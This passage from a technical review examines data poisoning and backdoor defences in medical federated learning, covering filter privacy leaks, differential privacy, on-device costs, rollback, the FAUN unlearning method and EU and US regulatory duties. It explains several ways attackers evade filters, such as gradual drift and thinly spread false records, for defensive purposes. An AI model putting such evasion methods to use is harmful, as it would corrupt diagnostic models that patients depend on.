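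Recording fingerprints takes little work compared with recording whole updates. In PPBFL, a transaction that stores 200 gradients uses 17.2 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computational work, and the paper gives the block limit as 30 million. A "gradient" here seems to be the value for a single parameter, since the gas used per gradient is enough to store only a few numbers. The model has about 252,000 parameters, so one full set of values would need about 1,260 transactions, each in its own block. A private blockchain, like the one in the tests, can set a higher limit, but every node still has to process all the data.

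Some designs replace the server with a blockchain. In *FIDELIS*, clients vote on updates and accept those that get more than half the votes. No single operator can then rig the result, but every client must examine every other client's update, so there are many potential eavesdroppers instead of one. The voters also need a clean public dataset to train their poison detector. In tests on photographs of cats and dogs, with a quarter of the clients malicious, the detector's F1 score was mostly between 70% and 75%.

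### What the filter's own statistics reveal

Filters that compare clients need some information from each one. In Chen and colleagues' clustering filter, clients share the centre of each cluster. The centre is an average, so it protects patients only when the cluster covers enough of them. If a hospital's cluster contains one record, the centre is that record's features. These shallow features preserve much of the original detail, so the server might be able to reconstruct a recognisable image or heartbeat.

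Larger clusters can also leak data if the server receives updates as they change. Suppose a cluster contains two arrhythmic beats with an average width of 160 milliseconds, and adding a third lowers the average to 150. If the server also has the beat counts, it can calculate the third beat's width: 3 × 150 − 2 × 160 = 130 milliseconds.

On a wearable, even a cluster of 500 beats describes only one person, so a centre in the region typical of an arrhythmia suggests that the wearer has one. The number of centres alone could reveal this, because *k*-FED works best when each device looks for as many clusters as it has kinds of beat. If a monitor starts sending two centres instead of one, its wearer may have developed an arrhythmia.

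Other statistics carry similar risks. FedNoRo's clients report their average loss for each class. If a hospital has only one patient with a rare disease, its average for that class is the model's loss on a single record, which is the kind of information membership inference exploits. PPBFL hides the gradients but publishes every device's similarity score, so a wearer with an unusual heart might stand out round after round.

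A hospital could withhold the centre of any cluster with fewer than, say, 20 patients. This would protect those patients, but the server would lose its reference point for rare conditions, where filters already make the most mistakes. Clients could instead use multi-party computation to share the centres among several nodes and reveal only the merged groups, though a group that came from one hospital would still expose that hospital.

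Another option is to add noise to the centres. If widths range from 60 to 200 milliseconds, changing one beat can move the average of *n* beats by at most 140/*n*. A standard method adds random noise with an average size of 140/(*n*·*ε*), where a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. With *ε* = 1, the noise averages a harmless 0.28 milliseconds for a cluster of 500 beats, but 28 milliseconds for a cluster of five. This protects only individual beats. Protecting everything about the wearer would take noise averaging 140 milliseconds, however many beats there were, which is twice the gap between the normal and arrhythmic averages in the earlier examples.

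### Noise and resistance to poisoning

This is a form of local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise before it sends anything. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, give the formal condition. For any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ in one record, and any report *y*,

P(*y* from *x*) ≤ e^*ε* · P(*y* from *x*′)

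The condition limits the influence of false records as well as genuine ones. With *ε* = 0.1, one poisoned record can make any given report at most 1.11 times as likely, and three can make it at most 1.35 times as likely. Thirty can make it up to about 20 times as likely, so the condition gives little protection against that many. Noise can therefore help against a malicious data provider who controls a few records on an honest device.

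Adding noise doesn't restrain a compromised client, which can leave the noise out. Wang and colleagues studied three ways of adding noise to federated training and found that malicious clients could seriously degrade the model under all three. Attacks designed to get past Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean also worked.

Noise added for privacy can give compromised devices more influence. Suppose a server asks 1,000 monitors whether their filters found poisoned data. 900 are honest and have found none, while the other 100 are compromised and always answer "yes". Each honest monitor gives the wrong answer with a known probability *f*, and the server corrects for this by subtracting *f* from the share of "yes" answers and dividing the result by 1 − 2*f*.

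| Privacy setting | Honest monitors that answer truthfully | Server's estimate of monitors with poison |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 10% |
| *ε* = 1 | 73% | 16% |
| *ε* = 0.1 | 52% | 105% |

The correction magnifies every answer to make up for the noise, including answers sent without noise. At the strongest privacy setting, a tenth of the monitors can make the server count every monitor as having found poison.

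Noise also makes bad updates harder to spot. In the earlier screening example, the honest updates averaged 1.075 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so an update of 2.5 would be more than nine standard deviations away. If every client added noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same update would be only about 1.4 standard deviations away, within the normal range of variation.

Poisoning is also harder to undo when the federation limits how much information each client may reveal in total. Wang and colleagues point out that once clients have used up this privacy budget, they can't readily retrain the model, even if an attack has ruined it.

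## Running a filter on medical devices: cost, recovery and legal duties

A filter that works in simulation still has to fit on real hardware, and its operators need a way to recover from poison that gets past it. Regulators also expect manufacturers to control how an approved model changes. Practical experience is limited because most medical federated learning has run only in simulation.

### How much of this is in use

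In *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, Santos and Keane (2026) propose a scale from 0 to 5 for how real a federation is. At Level 1, researchers split one dataset into pieces and treat each piece as a hospital. At Level 2, the records come from several hospitals, but the researchers gather them in one place first. At Level 3 and above, separate institutions keep their own records and share model updates, and at Level 5 training runs continuously inside live clinical systems. Chen and colleagues tested the clustering filter with ten clients simulated on one server, which is Level 1 on this scale.

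Few studies get as far as Level 3. Santos and Keane cite a 2024 review, *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, in which 5.2% of studies involved real clinical application. The figure in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* is 13%. Shi, Li and Cai's October 2026 review of 68 studies, *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, doesn't give a comparable figure in its overview, but most of the brain cancer studies it lists used public collections of scans such as BraTS. Researchers can divide such a collection among simulated hospitals without involving a real one.

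Of the 22 heart disease studies in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, nine used real data from several sites and eight relied mainly on simulation. These figures look better, but using real data from several sites is a looser test, because researchers can collect data from several hospitals without training a model at any of them.

Federated learning seems closer to routine use on hospital servers than on wearables. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* rates medical imaging as the closest to ready, probably because its data are standardised and hospitals already work together on it. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, which covers 17 studies on predicting mental health risks, found only a few pilots on real smartphones or embedded devices. A hospital that wants to run a filter on wearables therefore has few working examples to copy.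 Limited bandwidth can also make federated learning impractical in networks of medical devices, according to *A simulation study of differentially private federated learning*.

### Where the filter can run

| Place | What it can check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or wristband | One wearer's readings, with simple limits or clustering | Little memory and a small battery |
| Phone | One wearer's readings from several sensors | Relies on a secure connection to each sensor |
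| Gateway | Readings from a group of devices | An attacker who captures it controls all their data |
| Hospital server | The hospital's records and labels, with any method | Can't tell whether a device altered a reading before sending it |

There are few published measurements of the resources a filter uses on a device. The mental health review found that studies rarely report delay, energy use or bandwidth. The following figures are therefore estimates.

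The nRF52840, a chip used in wearables, has 256 kilobytes of working memory and runs at 64 megahertz. Suppose a wristband with this chip stores 600 labelled beats, describes each by 64 features and sorts them into five clusters with *k*-means. Each pass compares every beat with every centre, which takes 600 × 64 × 5 = 192,000 multiplications. Twenty passes take about 3.8 million. At ten clock cycles per multiplication, the wristband would finish in 0.6 seconds. If the chip draws 10 milliwatts, the clustering uses 6 millijoules, while a 100 milliamp-hour battery holds about 1,300 joules.

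Memory is a tighter constraint. The table of features takes up 38 kilobytes at one byte per feature, which leaves room for the model and the incoming signal. At four bytes per feature, it takes up 154 kilobytes, more than half of the total memory.

The wristband also has to calculate the features. This takes little extra computation if the filter uses the same network as the arrhythmia classifier, because the wristband already runs that network on each beat. A separate network would need its own memory.

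Sending the filter's results takes much less bandwidth than training the model. Five centres with 64 features each come to about 1.3 kilobytes. The model that AL-Mashakbah and colleagues trained on their gateways has 119,812 parameters, so a client would send and receive almost a megabyte in total in every round.

### Why gradient filters belong on a server

Filters such as GraCeFul and ProtegoFed compare the gradients of individual records, which takes far more memory than ordinary training. In training, a client can add up a batch's gradients as it calculates them, so it stores only one running total. A gradient filter has to keep a separate result for each record until it has compared them all.

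This is difficult on a wristband even with a tiny model. If a five-kilobyte model has 5,000 parameters and each number in a gradient takes four bytes, one gradient takes 20 kilobytes. The gradients for 600 beats take 12 megabytes, almost 50 times the chip's working memory. Keeping only the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies, as GraCeFul does, would reduce this to about 190 kilobytes, which would fit but leave little room for anything else.

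ProtegoFed uses 16,384 parameters per record, so 20,000 records need about 1.3 gigabytes, which an ordinary hospital server can hold. The server also has more records to compare than a single device does, which helps because gradient filters can fail when each client has only a few.

A reasonable split would be for the wristband to reject physically impossible readings and for the gateway or hospital server to run the clustering and gradient checks. This works only if the records are allowed to leave the wristband. Otherwise, the wristband has to use a simpler filter.

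### How often to filter again

ProtegoFed runs once, before the first training round, so it would miss any false records that arrive later. A heart monitor collects new beats all day, so its filter has to keep checking new records.

A client could hold each new record back from training and compare it with the cluster centres from the last full run, which takes only a few hundred multiplications. It would then repeat the full clustering whenever the number of stored records had grown by, say, 10%. A monitor whose store grew from 600 to 6,000 labelled beats would need 25 full runs, compared with 90 if it ran the filter daily and gained 60 labelled beats a day.

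Some events should trigger a full run at once, whatever the number of new records:

- somebody changes labels on existing records;
- the network that supplies the features changes substantially;
- another client reports confirmed poison;
- the device receives new firmware or reconnects after a security fault.

If the filter compares new records only with the latest centres, an attacker could add false beats that are each slightly wider than the last, so that the centre moves a little with every run and each new batch looks normal. Comparing them with a centre saved several months earlier would reveal the drift. However, the patient's heart may also have changed. A pacemaker can widen every beat from the day it is switched on, and the filter would then flag all of them until a clinician confirmed the reason.

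### Rolling back and retraining

If a hospital discovers poisoned records, deleting them doesn't undo their effect on the model. The simplest remedy is rollback, in which the server restores a version of the model saved before the poison arrived. These versions take little space to store, since a hundred copies of the gateway model above would need about 48 megabytes.

It is hard to know which earlier version of the model to restore. In the example with ten monitors, the backdoor began to work in round 25, but it had been building up since round 1. After round 24, its strength was 1.49, just below the 1.5 needed to change a diagnosis, so restoring that version would remove almost none of the backdoor. If nobody knows when the false records arrived, the only safe version may be the one from before training began. Devices that are offline during the rollback will keep using the poisoned model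 until they reconnect.

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned records is more thorough but slow. In *FedCARE* (2026), full retraining after one client had removed 10% of its records took 8,696 seconds, or almost two and a half hours. On real devices, the number of rounds could matter more than the computing time. If heart monitors train only while charging and complete one round a night, 200 rounds would take more than six months. Some patients will have returned their monitors by then, and a federation that uses differential privacy may have no privacy budget left.

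### Federated unlearning

Federated unlearning is meant to remove a client's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Zhao, Li and colleagues introduced one such method, FAUN, in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (May 2026). It starts once somebody has identified and excluded the malicious clients.

1. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates, to estimate the direction in which that client was pushing the model.
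2. It searches for a small extra change that makes this push as harmful as possible, measured by the model's error on a small set of clean data.
3. It averages the results for all the malicious clients and subtracts them from the shared model, while the honest clients carry on training.
4. After ten rounds of this, the honest clients train as usual for another 40.

In the main test, 20 clients trained a model to read handwritten digits, and six of them had put a small white square on 10% of their images. The original training took 200 rounds. The table compares FAUN with full retraining and three earlier unlearning methods.

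| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

FAUN came close to full retraining in less than a third of the time. Two of the earlier methods took longer than retraining and gave a less accurate model. On other data, FAUN left slightly more of the backdoor than retraining did. It reduced the attack success rate from 88.2% to 1.3% on small photographs and from 44.2% to 2.7% on news articles, while retraining reduced it to 0.2% and 0.7%.

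Why FAUN works isn't entirely clear. As Zhao and colleagues write the formulas, steps 2 and 3 move the model towards a point where its error on clean data is high, so the method may work partly by disrupting the poisoned model and letting the honest clients repair it. The subtraction does seem to matter, since the attack success rate fell below 10% after two rounds of it and below 1% after eight.

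Several of FAUN's requirements would be awkward in a medical federation. The server needs clean data and has to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. It also has to store recent updates from every client, because any client could turn out to be malicious. For 20 gateways and the model above, ten rounds of updates would take up about 96 megabytes, which is manageable. A more serious problem is that the last ten updates may be harmless if the attacker stopped adding false records long before anyone noticed.

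FAUN also removes whole clients. This did little harm in the main test because the honest clients had similar data. When Zhao and colleagues tested non-IID data, the attack success rate stayed below 3%, but they don't report the model's accuracy. If the poisoned client were the only heart clinic in a federation, excluding it could remove much of the model's ability to recognise rare arrhythmias. And if a faulty labelling service had put a few false records on every client, there would be no honest clients left to repair the model.

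Other unlearning methods have had mixed results. *FedCARE* reports that its method reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0% with a clean accuracy of 79.42%, but that two competing methods left the success rate above 25%. *FedUP* (2025) removes some of the model's parameters and then resumes training. It needed far fewer rounds than full retraining, though generally more rounds with non-IID data than with evenly distributed data.

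A hospital therefore has to test whether unlearning worked, which is difficult without knowing the trigger. Clean accuracy doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone, since it was 97.8% on the digits while the backdoor still worked almost every time. Confirmed poisoned records are worth keeping in quarantine because they contain the trigger, so the hospital can use them to measure the attack success rate before and after the repair.

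### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning).

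Article 15 doesn't prescribe a method. A local filter would help meet the requirement to prevent and detect attacks, and rollback or unlearning would help meet the requirement to resolve them. The duty falls mainly on the provider, usually the manufacturer that sells the system under its own name. A manufacturer that relies on filters in hospitals it doesn't run would need to show that they work.

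An AI medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires such an assessment for most software that monitors the body or informs a diagnosis, so an arrhythmia classifier would normally count as high-risk.

Article 15 won't apply to such devices until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, set that date. It is a year later than planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Legislators had considered removing medical devices from the direct reach of the Act's high-risk rules, but the final text keeps them subject to both the Act and medical device law.

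The amending law affects manufacturers in three other ways.

- **Older models.** If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before August 2028, it can go on selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, which may include those in public hospitals.
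- **Overlapping rules.** By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where the MDR already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers needn't meet the same requirement twice. The MDR requires information security but doesn't mention data poisoning, so it would be hard to treat it as a full substitute for Article 15.
- **Suppliers.** A manufacturer needs a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI tools and components, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. This would probably include a company that supplies the filter.

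The MDR, which already applies, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and to specify the security measures the device needs, such as protection against unauthorised access. They also have to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. If a poisoned classifier missed a dangerous arrhythmia and the patient came to serious harm, the manufacturer would have to report the incident even if nobody had yet found the false records.

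Manufacturers need only a single integrated assessment to cover both laws, as Team-NB confirms in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*. Team-NB is an association of the bodies that carry out these assessments, and it warns that its members may first need a new designation under the AI Act.

These rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the MDR to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). The Parliament's public health committee adopted its negotiating position on the proposal on 3 December 2026, but the changes are not yet law. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and have the Commission write AI rules specifically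 for medical devices. It also wants to allow some updates without a full reassessment, which would suit models that retrain often.

### Duties in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15, but federal law has required cybersecurity plans for new internet-connected medical devices since 2023. A manufacturer applying to the FDA must list the device's software components and explain how it will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, updated in June 2025, describes what an application should contain. The guidance itself isn't binding, though manufacturers have good reason to follow it.

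A draft FDA guidance from January 2025 specifically addresses AI-enabled devices and lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider. Neither document requires a filter on each client.

A model trained by federated learning may keep changing after the FDA has authorised it. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

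The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider set out in advance and that were part of the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

A filter would fit naturally into such a plan, since the plan should explain how the manufacturer manages its training data. The plan should also include the recovery method. Restoring an earlier version that has already passed its tests should be fairly easy to justify. Unlearning produces a new, untested version, so a manufacturer that left unlearning out of its plan may have to seek authorisation during an attack, while the poisoned model is still in use.

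### Privacy law and detection across hospitals

In the Spanish newspaper article *Veneno digital*, Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. They say that finding a subtle attack would mean comparing information about thousands of patients from different hospitals, which data-protection rules such as the GDPR restrict. They call this a "security paradox" because the law protects patients' privacy but may also hide attackers for long periods.

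An attacker can spread false records so thinly across hospitals that none has enough of them to see a pattern, and GraCeFul missed far more poisoned data when ten clients ran it separately.

Under recent changes to the AI Act, Article 4a allows providers to process sensitive data, including health records, to detect and correct bias, but only when other data won't suffice. Providers can't pass the data to anyone else and must delete them afterwards. The article doesn't mention poisoning. A bias check might still reveal an attack aimed at one group of patients, although each hospital would have to find it in its own records.

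The GDPR does, however, permit the use of health data for some purposes in the public interest, including the quality and safety of medical devices, if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards. Vega Barbas and colleagues don't name the provision they see as an obstacle. Legislators could specifically permit poisoning checks, as they did for bias checks.

Hospitals can also compare records without pooling them, as ProtegoFed's clients did by exchanging only cluster centres. If zero-knowledge proofs become small enough, they could also provide evidence that each client had applied its filter.

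This reply also has a weakness, because a cluster centre from one person's heart monitor describes that person and may well fall under the GDPR.

Vega Barbas and colleagues propose a remedy that also doesn't require pooled records. Several different AI systems, including older versions and models from other suppliers, would examine each case, and a person would review any case on which the systems disagree. An attacker would then have to poison several models in the same way. The remedy would work less well if all the models had been trained on the same falsified labels, because they might then agree on the wrong answer.

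Privacy law seems to make thinly spread poison harder to find, but changing the law wouldn't solve the whole problem. Even with permission to pool records, hospitals would need compatible formats, a secure place to keep the data and a filter that works on unusual patients. The pooled records would also attract attackers.
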